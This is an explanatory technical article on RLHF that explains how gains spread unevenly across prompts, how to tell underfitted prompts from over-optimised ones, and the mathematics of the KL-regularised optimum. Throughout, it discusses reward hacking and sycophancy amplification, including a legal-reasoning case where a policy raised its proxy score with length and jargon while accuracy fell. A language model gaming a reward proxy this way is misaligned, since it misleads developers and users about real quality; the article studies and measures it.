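# Uneven Improvement Across Prompts in RLHF: Underfitting and Over-optimisation Under One Fixed Reward Model

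## How RLHF optimises one average over many prompts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. Developers collect human judgements on pairs of answers, train a second network, called the reward model, to predict those judgements, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This training raises the average score over many thousands of prompts. The average can rise while the answers to some prompts don't improve and the answers to others score higher without being better.

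### From preference pairs to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written mainly for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline, which begins with a language model trained on a very large corpus to continue text. Developers then train this model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which produces the base policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt.

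Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. In one example from the survey, the prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and cautioned the reader to check recent sources. The annotator preferred the second answer. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so comparisons are cheaper to collect. Developers train a reward model on these comparisons. It is usually a pretrained language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a response y.

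The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects these numbers to the annotators' choices:

p(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. This amounts to logistic regression on score differences (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026).

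Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, and this has an odd consequence. Suppose someone adds an amount C(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, with a different amount for each prompt. Then

(r(x, y1) + C(x)) − (r(x, y2) + C(x)) = r(x, y1) − r(x, y2)

and every predicted probability stays as it was. No quantity of preference data can therefore determine C(x), a point that Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, made central to their method. Scores of 1 and 3 on one prompt, and of 11 and 13 on another, describe the same state of affairs: two responses, the better of which wins 88% of the time. The 11 is no evidence that its response is any better than the one with a 3. Scores are comparable within a prompt, but their levels are not comparable across prompts.

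A trained reward model's scores have a definite level on each prompt, and that level can look meaningful. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for turning a pretrained open model into an assistant, reports running a reward model over several public preference datasets. In the dataset with by far the longest responses, both the chosen and the rejected responses got high positive scores. We can't tell from those scores alone whether the answers were good or whether the reward model gives higher scores on that sort of prompt. Gains are safer to work with. If the new policy's responses to a prompt score 2 points more than the base policy's responses to the same prompt, that difference doesn't depend on C(x).

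### The objective and how training pursues it

With the reward model finished, developers usually freeze it and train the policy to maximise

J(π) = E_x { E_y [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(·|x) ‖ π₀(·|x) ) }

Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the base policy. The outer average, E_x, runs over prompts x drawn from the training collection, and the inner average, E_y, runs over responses y that π gives to each prompt. The score r(x, y) is the proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, the quality people actually want. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over π's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π comes to favour responses that π₀ would rarely have produced. The number β, which some papers write as γ or τ, sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence. Liu and colleagues justify the penalty on the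 grounds that a policy far from its starting point may be exploiting weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving.

The objective contains no term for how evenly gains are spread across prompts. With N equally frequent prompts, each contributes one Nth of the total, so a large gain on one can fully compensate for a missing gain on another. The offset C(x) adds the same constant to J for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. When Wang and colleagues subtracted a reference score from each prompt's rewards and changed nothing else, their results did not improve on ordinary RLHF. The offset matters only when the scores are transformed nonlinearly, as with the log-sigmoid transformation.

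A formula exists for the policy that maximises J exactly, but in practice developers approach that policy in small steps, with a policy gradient method. The policy samples responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. The algorithm compares each score with an estimate of the average score for that prompt, then shifts the policy's parameters to make above-average responses more likely and below-average ones less likely. The further a score is from the average, the larger the shift. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used version from 2017, also limits the size of each step. It clips the ratio between a response's new and old probability, so that pushing the ratio outside a narrow band brings no further benefit. The same parameters produce the responses to every prompt, and each step follows the combined signal from the whole batch.

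Best-of-n is a simpler way to optimise against the same scores without any training. It draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The standard formula for its drift from the base policy, KL = log n − (n − 1)/n, depends only on n and gives about 5.9 for n = 1,000. Researchers like the method because it separates the effects of the reward model from those of a training algorithm.

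### RLHF in 2026

Many developers now also train on prompts whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. These verifiable rewards have mostly supplemented learned reward models rather than replaced them. The final stage of *Rufus-Air* is reinforcement learning against an off-the-shelf reward model of 8 billion parameters, on 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards first, then RLHF in a separate stage meant to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses verifiers for checkable tasks and a generative reward model for the rest. This reward model is a language model that reasons about a response before judging it, and it compares each response with a fixed reference response. NVIDIA adopted a similar comparison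 for the chat-focused model in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which it trained primarily with RLHF. A single run can also use both kinds of reward, as in experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) where a rule-based verifier scores the mathematics prompts and a reward model scores the chat prompts.

Some developers do not use a reward model. JetBrains trained its Mellum 2 models on verifiable rewards alone. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the company could avoid a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the training signal. Few open-ended requests can be checked this way. When a checker is correct, the proxy reward is also the same as the true reward. Experiments on checkable tasks can therefore show why some prompts fail to improve, but they show much less about what happens when a learned score diverges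 from real quality.

### Over-optimisation, as measured on the average

This divergence is called over-optimisation. Measuring it with human labels is expensive because the true reward has to be estimated repeatedly during optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against the proxies using PPO and best-of-n. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

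Two simple curves fitted the average gold gain R. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, they are

best-of-n: R = d (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (a − b·log d)

where the constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a stands for the early benefit of optimising and b for the harm that builds up with distance. For best-of-n the peak comes at d = a/2b, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, and more preference data also helped. The best-of-n curve did well in a fair test: the researchers chose its form from data up to n = 1,000 and only afterwards ran the experiment out to n = 60,000.

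Gao and colleagues set the KL penalty coefficient β to zero in most of their PPO runs. When they added a penalty, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty worked like stopping early. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says instead that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given distance. The 2022 measurements do not support this, though Gao and colleagues warned that their result might be sensitive to the training settings.

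A gold model only stands in for human judgement, and it may make the same errors as proxies built in the same way. However, some evidence from human preferences supports the same conclusion. Lambert recounts an experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022), who split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer produced gains on the other.

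In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the largest average gold gain in their experiments grew with the square root of log M, where M is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy. Over the range they tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M rises by only about 40%. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, and left policy training for future work. For each reward model, they also picked the n with the highest mean gain over 128 test prompts. That n applied to every prompt, including any whose own gold score had peaked at a much smaller n and any whose score could still rise.

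### What an average gain of +1 can hide

A model might be trained on two prompts, one asking why the sky is blue and one asking for a letter of complaint to a landlord. If the explanations score the same after training and the letters score 2 points more, the average gain is 1 point, the same as if both prompts had gained 1 point. The Bradley–Terry model gives different win rates in the two cases. If both prompts gained 1 point, a new response with a 1-point lead over an old one would win 73% of comparisons on either prompt. If only the letters improved, a new letter with a 2-point lead would win 88% of comparisons and a new explanation would win 50%.

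Even the 88% is only the reward model's prediction. The letters may have improved, or they may have become longer and more legalistic in a way that happens to score well. If a separate judge finds them no better than before, the average of +1 includes one prompt that training failed to help and another on which it raised only the score.

An *underfitted prompt* is one whose responses could be better but hardly improve during training, so both its proxy reward and its true reward stay near their starting values. A prompt that the base policy already answers perfectly also shows no gain, but it is not underfitted. An *over-optimised prompt* is one whose proxy reward keeps rising while its true reward stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues use "underfitting" for cases "where some prompts are not improved", and discuss it alongside reward hacking, their term for exploiting a reward model's errors.

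In the older, statistical sense of the term, a reward model underfits when it fails to match even the preference data it learned from. In *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimisation, a small reward model reached only 60–61% accuracy on its own training pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The experimenters then froze it and used it for every policy they trained. Such a reward model is a poor guide on many prompts. An underfitted prompt, by contrast, is one on which the policy falls short, and this can happen even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly.

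Over-optimisation also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy, as Lambert explains, has become better at earning the proxy reward, and may do so even on prompts it wasn't trained on, but the reward itself is flawed.

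## Measuring improvement prompt by prompt

An average can't separate underfitted prompts from over-optimised ones, so researchers have to measure each prompt on its own. A basic protocol has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, either from the training collection or held out from it.
2. For each prompt, sample k responses from the base policy and k from the trained policy, with the same temperature and length limit.
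3. Score all 2k responses with the reward model that supplied the training signal, and again with an evaluator that played no part in training. The evaluator's scores serve as an estimate of true reward.
4. For each prompt and each set of scores, subtract the average for the base responses from the average for the new ones.

In short training runs, it may matter little whether improvement is measured on training or test prompts. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained language models against 13 reward models and found that average gains were nearly identical on training and test prompts.

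### Three ways to express a gain

The fourth step gives the raw gain. The offset C(x) cancels in the subtraction, but the raw gain does not account for how much room there was to improve. A gain of 1 point is a large shift if the base policy's responses to a prompt all score within a few tenths of a point of each other, but a small one if their scores range over 8 points.

Dividing the raw gain on a prompt by the base policy's reward spread on that prompt corrects for differences in spread between prompts. The mathematical model of Aouad and colleagues supports this division because it makes the maximum gain proportional to the spread. If the gold rewards of possible responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy within a KL divergence K of the base policy can gain more than σ√(2K) on average. At K = 2, this limit is twice the spread, or 4 points on a prompt with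 a spread of 2 and 1 point on a prompt with a spread of 0.5. However, when all responses to a prompt are nearly equal, dividing by the small spread can make a trivial improvement look large.

The third measure is the share of new responses that score above a chosen percentile of the base responses. Wang and colleagues used the 85th percentile for helpfulness and the 95th for harmlessness, chosen to be high enough to distinguish the methods they compared. An unchanged policy scores above the 85th percentile 15% of the time.

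Three invented prompts show how the measures disagree. The table assumes normally distributed scores and a spread that training leaves unchanged.

| Prompt | Base spread | Raw gain | Gain divided by spread | Share above the 85th quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of complaint to a landlord | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 30% |
| Why the sky is blue | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 83% |
| Capital of France | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 83% |

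The first two prompts have the same raw gain, but only the second has moved far from where it started. The last two look equally successful on the second and third measures, although a response that leads by 0.1 points has only a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison.

The quantile share also saturates. It is already above 97% at a gain of three spreads, so it barely changes if the policy gains six, and a response with a suspiciously extreme score counts the same as one just over the threshold. The share also ignores how low the scores below the threshold are. If half of the new responses are excellent and the other half are useless, the share is 50%, which looks like a clear improvement on 15%. An average can hide the same split, so it's worth keeping all 2k scores.

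### Comparing policies at equal KL divergence

A policy that has moved further from the base policy has usually gained more proxy reward and had more opportunity to exploit the reward model. If one training method leaves fewer over-optimised prompts than another, this may simply be because its policy moved less.

Using the same penalty β in both runs doesn't solve this. Halving every reward shifts the balance between reward and penalty just as doubling β does, so at the same β, any method that compresses the scores will keep the policy closer to the reference model. Wang and colleagues needed a smaller penalty with their transformed rewards to reach the same divergence as with raw ones. They trained policies at many penalty strengths, paired those with about the same KL divergence, and used these matched policies in their histograms of per-prompt rewards.

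Matching works best between runs of the same algorithm. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same amount of optimisation or over-optimisation. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike. They advised against using KL to compare different kinds of optimiser. A policy can also change in ways unrelated to reward, which adds divergence without any gain.

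Policies with the same average divergence can also differ in how that divergence is spread across prompts. One policy may have a divergence of 5 on each of two prompts, while another has 0 on the first and 10 on the second. Both average 5, but the second policy hasn't changed its answers to the first prompt at all. The k new responses to each prompt are enough to estimate the divergence on that prompt.

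### Reading the proxy gain and the true gain together

With two gains for each prompt, one from the reward model and one from the evaluator, prompts fall into four groups.

| Proxy reward | True reward | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Flat | Underfitted, or already good |
| Up | Up | Improved |
| Up | Flat or down | Over-optimised |
| Flat | Up or down | Evaluator noise, or transfer from other prompts |

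Prompts in the first group need a further check of how the evaluator scores their base responses. If a few responses score much higher than the rest, the policy could have learned to produce such answers more often, and the prompt is underfitted. If all the responses score alike, they may be all good or all bad, and comparing them with an answer from a stronger model or a person can settle which. The level of the proxy score is only a rough guide to this. On HelpSteer, a public dataset of rated responses, *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) found correlations of 0.40 to 0.58 between a prompt's average score from a model and its average human rating.

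In the last group, the policy's answers may have changed in ways that matter to the evaluator but hardly affect the reward model's score. Training on other prompts can cause this through the shared parameters. A prompt's proxy reward can also fall while the average rises, but the table doesn't include this case.

Comparing a prompt's scores only before and after training can miss over-optimisation that began partway through. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports an example from training on medical questions, where the reward came from scoring answers against written criteria rather than from a learned reward model. The average gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score rose to 72%. If a single prompt follows such a curve and ends above its starting point, a before-and-after comparison will classify it as improved. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the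 Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) of methods such as best-of-n, in which true reward could also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. Scoring a few intermediate checkpoints shows which of these patterns a prompt followed.

### How much of a measured gain is chance

"Flat" and "up" only mean something relative to the sampling error. If a prompt's responses have a spread of s, the average of k of them has a standard error of s/√k, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of

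s · √(2/k)

With s = 1 and k = 10, the standard error is 0.45. If training changed nothing on 1,000 prompts, the measured score would still fall by more than 0.45 points on about 160 of them and rise by more than 0.45 on about another 160. With k = 64, the standard error drops to 0.18. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 200 responses per prompt from each policy.

The overall average does not have this problem. Over 1,000 prompts at k = 10, sampling responses adds an error of only about 0.014 to the mean gain. An experiment can therefore measure the average gain very precisely and still provide little information about any single prompt.

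A stricter threshold reduces false positives but misses more real gains. If researchers count a prompt as improved only when its gain exceeds two standard errors, about 23 of 1,000 unchanged prompts will pass by chance. A prompt with a real gain of 0.5 points has only a 19% chance of passing at k = 10, compared with about 80% at k = 64. With a small sample, many "underfitted" prompts may therefore have improved without the experiment detecting it.

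With ten responses, the estimate of the spread also has an error of roughly 24%, and the estimate of the 85th percentile is even worse. Wang and colleagues drew 64 base responses per prompt, then trained two models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the prompt. They calculated the percentile from these predictions by assuming a normal distribution. This pools information across prompts but introduces errors where the scores aren't normal.

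Drawing a second batch of k base responses for each prompt shows how much scatter appears without any training. If the histogram of measured gains is no wider than the histogram of differences between the two base batches, there is no sign that some prompts gained more than others.

Sampling more responses can't remove random variation between training runs. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained some of their reward models with the logged settings, the old and new versions ranked only 81–85% of response pairs the same way. Policy training may be just as variable, in which case the set of prompts that fail to improve will differ somewhat from run to run. In a different experiment with five runs per condition, they computed confidence intervals by resampling both prompts and runs, which accounts for variation in both.

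### Regression to the mean

Sorting prompts by their measured starting score and comparing the gains of the bottom and top groups doesn't show whether training helps the prompts that started out worst. The bottom group will show the larger gain even if training did nothing.

Prompts score at the bottom partly because their answers are poor and partly because their k base responses were unlucky draws. The new responses are drawn afresh and on average are not unlucky, so the measured score goes up. Scores at the top fall for the same reason, since those base responses were partly lucky draws.

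Suppose the evaluator rates all prompts on one scale, the prompts' real starting averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, and scores within each prompt have a standard deviation of 1. With k = 10, the variance of the real averages is 0.25 and the variance of the sampling error is 0.1. A fresh sample should then show 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.1), or 71%, of a prompt's original distance from the overall mean. The lowest-scoring tenth of prompts will therefore seem to gain 0.3 points and the highest-scoring tenth will seem to lose 0.3, with no change in the policy. Gao and colleagues used the same formula to work out how much of a noisy proxy score reflects gold reward.

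Researchers can avoid this problem by using one batch of base responses to sort the prompts and a second, independent batch to compute the gains. The luck that put a prompt in the bottom group then doesn't affect its measured gain. The same precaution applies when they group prompts by any other quantity estimated from the base responses, including the spread.

If researchers sort prompts into groups by proxy reward, the groups will also differ in the kinds of prompt they contain. *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) reports that a prompt's average reward is predictable from the prompt alone. A group with low starting scores may therefore contain many prompts of a type that the reward model scores low regardless of the answer.

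### What an evaluator can get wrong

An evaluator with the same weaknesses as the reward model will give high scores to the same bad answers, so over-optimised prompts will look improved. If the evaluator is too coarse or noisy to detect real differences, a prompt's estimated true reward will stay flat while its proxy reward rises, and it will look over-optimised even though it improved.

The first danger is greatest when the evaluator and the proxy learned from the same data. For one of their evaluators, Wang and colleagues trained a larger reward model on the same preference dataset as the proxy. This model could expose errors caused by the proxy's small size, but if the annotators had tended to choose longer answers regardless of quality, both models could have learned to reward length. As a second check, the researchers asked PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, which of two answers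 was better. They presented the answers in both orders and took eight samples for each order.

Two reward models from different developers aren't necessarily independent. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski list four released reward models with documented training on the same public dataset, HelpSteer2. They also found that differences between prompts accounted for a larger share of the variation in scores than in human ratings for every model they tested, including two closed Anthropic language models used as judges. On HelpSteer, that share was 45–65% for 18 released models and 26% for human ratings, or between 32% and 42% after correcting for noise in the ratings. Much of the excess would cancel in a before-and-after comparison on the same prompt, so this finding doesn't by itself invalidate measured gains, but it shows that quite different kinds of evaluators can depart from human raters in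 the same direction.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) provides evidence of the second danger. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, and its scores correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference scores, but at only 0.27 within prompts. Much of the overall agreement was about which prompts had good answers in general, which does not help to measure gains. GPT-5 also used only about 20 distinct values on a scale from 0 to 100, so about two thirds of the pairs it scored were tied, and a better new answer may get the same score as the old one.

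When the judge compared two answers directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% on a separate set of 7,000 pairs. The share of the possible improvement that the judge's choices captured rose from 21% to 61%, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflated both figures. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites earlier findings that judges' decisions in direct comparisons depend on the order of the answers even when their quality is the same, which is why Wang and colleagues tried both orders. It also cites a test of five judges in 25 languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and was worse for languages with little training data. Evaluator noise can therefore differ between groups of prompts, so an apparent gap in improvement between English and Swahili prompts might come from the judge.

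Repeating the analysis with several evaluators is a reasonable safeguard. Shang and colleagues simulated true reward with a reward model they had not used in training, then found similar trends with a second reward model and a GPT judge. People could also rate a small sample of responses from each of the four groups to test for both kinds of error.

### What published work reports

Few papers publish results for individual prompts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang et al.) reports gains averaged over prompts, and *Rubric Dropout* plots average curves. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines a reward model's accuracy separately for each prompt and evaluates policies on ten responses per prompt, but it reports only means for both.

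Some reward model benchmarks report more than overall accuracy. *RMGAP* (2026) breaks accuracy down by domain and also tests whether a reward model ranks the same four responses consistently when the prompt is reworded. Landesberg computed the agreement between the judge's ranking and the reference ranking for each prompt, then published the mean, 0.26. Even a full list of per-prompt accuracies would need careful interpretation, because accuracy depends on whose responses the reward model is ranking. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, a reward model trained only on responses from other models correctly ranked 76% of pairs of such responses, but only 59% of pairs from the policy about to be trained.

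The clearest plots of individual prompts come from older work. In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) plotted the average and spread of rewards for each of 5,000 training prompts per dataset, before and after training. They found that the change in a prompt's average reward correlated with its initial spread. They used ten responses per prompt, and the rewards did not come from human feedback.

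A recent exception is *Better Call Reward* (2026), on training a language model for legal reasoning. The questions had known answers, so the experimenters could mark each response right or wrong without a judge. During training, the proxy reward rose and the answers gained length, citations and legal jargon. The model went from right to wrong on 141 of 320 held-out questions, and from wrong to right on only 4. Many different mixtures of gains and losses could have produced the overall fall in accuracy of 43 percentage points, but the counts for individual questions show that it did not hide a large group of improvements.

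## What the ideal optimum does to each prompt

Some unevenness would remain even if training found the best possible policy. Maximising the objective J changes the policy a lot on some prompts and almost not at all on others, depending mainly on how much the reward model's scores vary between responses to the same prompt.

### The optimum for a single prompt

Suppose the policy could take any distribution over responses to one prompt without affecting its responses to the others. J is an average with one term per prompt, so the best policy maximises each term separately. For a prompt x, the best distribution is

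π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over the base policy's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. It keeps every response that the base policy could give and shifts probability towards those with higher scores.

*Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π₀) + β log Z(x). Substituting this into the term for prompt x gives, for any policy π,

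E_y[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the last part depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* is the unique maximiser. The formula is much older than RLHF. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it independently.

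The offset C(x) cancels here too, because it multiplies every weight and Z(x) by the same factor. The scores therefore affect the optimum only through their differences. If one response scores d points higher than another, tilting multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(d/β). At β = 1, that factor is about 1.1 for a difference of 0.1 points and about 55 for a difference of 4 points. If all responses to a prompt have the same score, the optimum is the base policy.

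### An illustration with normally distributed scores

Suppose the base policy's scores on a prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and reward spread s. Multiplying the bell curve exp(−(r − m)²/2s²) by exp(r/β) and completing the square gives another bell curve, with the same spread and with mean m + s²/β. The optimum therefore has

gain = s²/β and KL = s²/(2β²)

In a hypothetical example with β = 1, a prompt with s = 0.2 gains 0.04 points at a KL divergence of 0.02, while a prompt with s = 2 gains 4 points at a divergence of 2. A spread 10 times larger makes both the gain and the divergence 100 times larger.

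Dividing each gain by the prompt's spread, s, gives s/β, which is 0.2 for the narrow prompt and 2 for the wide one, so the difference shrinks but remains. About 20% of new responses to the narrow prompt would score above the 85th percentile of the base responses, compared with 83% for the wide prompt. Both results are optimal under the objective, although a developer might mistake the narrow prompt's small gain for a training failure.

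### When the scores are not normal

Real scores may be skewed or bunched together. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the gain at the optimum for any distribution of scores:

gain = β · [ KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*) ]

In the normal case, the two divergences are equal and the formula again gives s²/β. The researchers also rewrote the gain as the covariance, under the base policy, between a response's score and its tilting weight, exp(r/β)/Z(x). Developers can therefore forecast the gain on each prompt before training by scoring a sample of base responses. In the experiments, the estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, though more were needed when β was small. Aouad and colleagues applied the same kind of reweighting to 8,192 base responses per prompt, calculated a gold reward and a KL divergence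 for each prompt's pool, and then averaged over prompts.

When β is large, the spread alone approximately predicts the gain. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that weak optimisation changes the average of any bounded quantity by roughly its covariance with the reward, divided by β. For the reward itself, that covariance is the variance s², so the gain is about s²/β.

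Under stronger optimisation, a prompt's gain also depends on the shape of its score distribution. For example, two prompts whose base responses score either 4 or 0 have the same spread of 0.4 if 1% of responses score 4 on the first prompt and 99% do on the second. At β = 1, the first gains 1.38 points, because the share of responses scoring 4 rises from 1% to 36%. The second gains only 0.04, because almost all of its responses already scored 4. A prompt with a small spread can therefore still improve considerably at the optimum.

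### When little change is the right result

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small spread means that the reward model predicts nearly even preferences. With s = 0.2, the favourite has less than a 55% chance of winning in half of all pairs of base responses. With s = 2, that threshold rises to 87%. If the reward model is right about the narrow prompt, people would hardly notice which of its responses they received, and the policy is right to leave those responses unchanged. Such a prompt might be a factual question that the base policy always answers well, or a request for a birthday greeting where many versions are equally welcome.

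A prompt that changes little is underfitted if better responses exist but the optimum does not favour them enough. This can happen because the base policy rarely produces them. Suppose one response in 1,000 scores 4 points higher than all the others, enough to win 98% of comparisons. At β = 1, the optimum still produces it only about 5% of the time. To reach 50%, it would need a lead of 6.9 points, or 13.8 if its initial probability were one in a million. Tilting can't produce a response that has zero probability under the base policy. A sample of 1,000 base responses would probably miss a one-in-a-million answer, so a forecast based on it would wrongly show no possible improvement for the prompt.

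The other cause is a reward model that fails to separate good responses from bad ones. If it gives a correct explanation and a subtly wrong one the same score, their relative probabilities stay the same at every β. A reward model that ranks responses perfectly can still limit the gain if its scores are too close together. Suppose the true rewards have a standard deviation of 2, and the reward model keeps their order but compresses the standard deviation to 0.2. With normally distributed scores and β = 1, the covariance formula gives a true gain of 0.4, compared with 4 from training on the true reward.

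Shapira and colleagues studied prompts in which a user states a false belief. In their formula, the change in how often the policy agrees is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of base responses that agree. They point out that this product is close to zero when the base policy is confident in the correct answer, so the policy barely shifts towards agreement. The lack of change is justified in that case. However, p(1 − p) is also close to zero when the base policy almost always agrees with the false belief, and then weak optimisation barely corrects an obvious fault. The reward spread can be equally small in both cases.

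### Why lowering β does not help the weak prompts alone

Reducing the penalty seems an obvious way to get more improvement on the narrow prompt. The normal example shows how doing so affects both prompts.

| β | Gain, s = 0.2 | KL, s = 0.2 | Gain, s = 2 | KL, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2 | 40 | 200 |

Halving β doubles both gains and quadruples both divergences, so the hundredfold difference between the prompts remains. When the narrow prompt has gained 0.4 points, the wide one should in theory be 20 spreads above its starting average. Real responses would not score that high, so the normal model would stop applying long before that point.

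Lowering β also magnifies the reward model's errors on every prompt. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the optimum overweights it relative to the others by a factor of exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Monteiro Paes and colleagues say this exponential growth is why aggressive optimisation against a proxy leads to reward hacking. Raising β limits the damage on wide prompts but shrinks the already small gains on narrow ones.

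The same imbalance appears when developers limit the average KL divergence instead of choosing β directly. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, writes the problem with a limit on the average over prompts and a single multiplier that enforces it and plays the role of β. In the example with β = 1, the average divergence is 1.01, and the wide prompt accounts for 99% of the total. This split maximises the average reward because a little extra divergence raises the score more on the wide prompt.

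Giving each prompt a divergence of 1.01 would require a β of about 0.14 on the narrow prompt and 1.41 on the wide one. The narrow prompt's gain would rise from 0.04 to 0.28 points, and the wide prompt's would fall from 4 to 2.84. The gains would be more even, but the average gain in proxy reward would fall from 2.02 to 1.56.

Best-of-n has roughly the same KL divergence on every prompt. Mroueh proves that the standard formula for this divergence, which depends only on n, is an upper limit for every prompt, and that best-of-n reaches the limit when scores vary continuously without ties. With n = 10 and normally distributed scores, the best response is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the gain is 0.31 on the prompt with standard deviation s = 0.2 and 3.1 on the prompt with s = 2. The gains are proportional to s instead of s², so they differ by a factor of 10.

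Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-n came close to the highest possible average reward at every level of divergence on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful prompts. In the normal model, equal divergence on every prompt comes this close only when the prompts' reward spreads are fairly similar, so spreads may have varied less within each task than between the two invented prompts. A training set that mixes many kinds of request could behave differently.

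Even after an extensive search over settings, the best runs of PPO and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a related algorithm that estimates a prompt's average score from a group of sampled responses, achieved only a fraction of the gain that best-of-n achieved at the same divergence. Shapira and colleagues treat π* as what PPO approximates when it runs close to convergence with a flexible enough model, but these runs were far from π*. The formula is therefore a guide to what the objective favours, and a trained policy may distribute its gains differently, partly because a small spread also weakens the gradients that training relies on.

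### Penalties that vary

Developers often adjust β during training to keep the average KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. For example, the controller for the visual reasoning system in *Pixelis* (2026) raises β when the divergence per token is above 0.15 and lowers β when the divergence is below that. This changes how far the policy moves overall, but every prompt in a training step still has the same β.

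Other methods vary the penalty within a prompt. *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaces β with β₀ − A for each response, where A is the response's advantage, a measure of how far its score exceeds the prompt's average. The penalty therefore weakens as a response's score rises. In the GRPO version, the advantages for each prompt average zero, so before any clipping the coefficient averages β₀ on both narrow and wide prompts. Fan and colleagues report improvements over ordinary GRPO in language-model training, but these results don't show how the method affects the balance between prompts. *Se-DPO* (2026) varies the penalty between token positions within a response.

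*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) multiplies the penalty on each token by the absolute value of its advantage. This improved results in the reported comparisons, both for KL and for another divergence measure. The paper's explanation is that a constant penalty is too strict where advantages are small and too loose where they are large, much like a single β applied to narrow and wide prompts. The experiments measured final-answer accuracy, so they are evidence about checkable tasks. The mismatch should also arise with a learned reward model, but there a small advantage may be just noise, and relaxing the penalty would then do harm.

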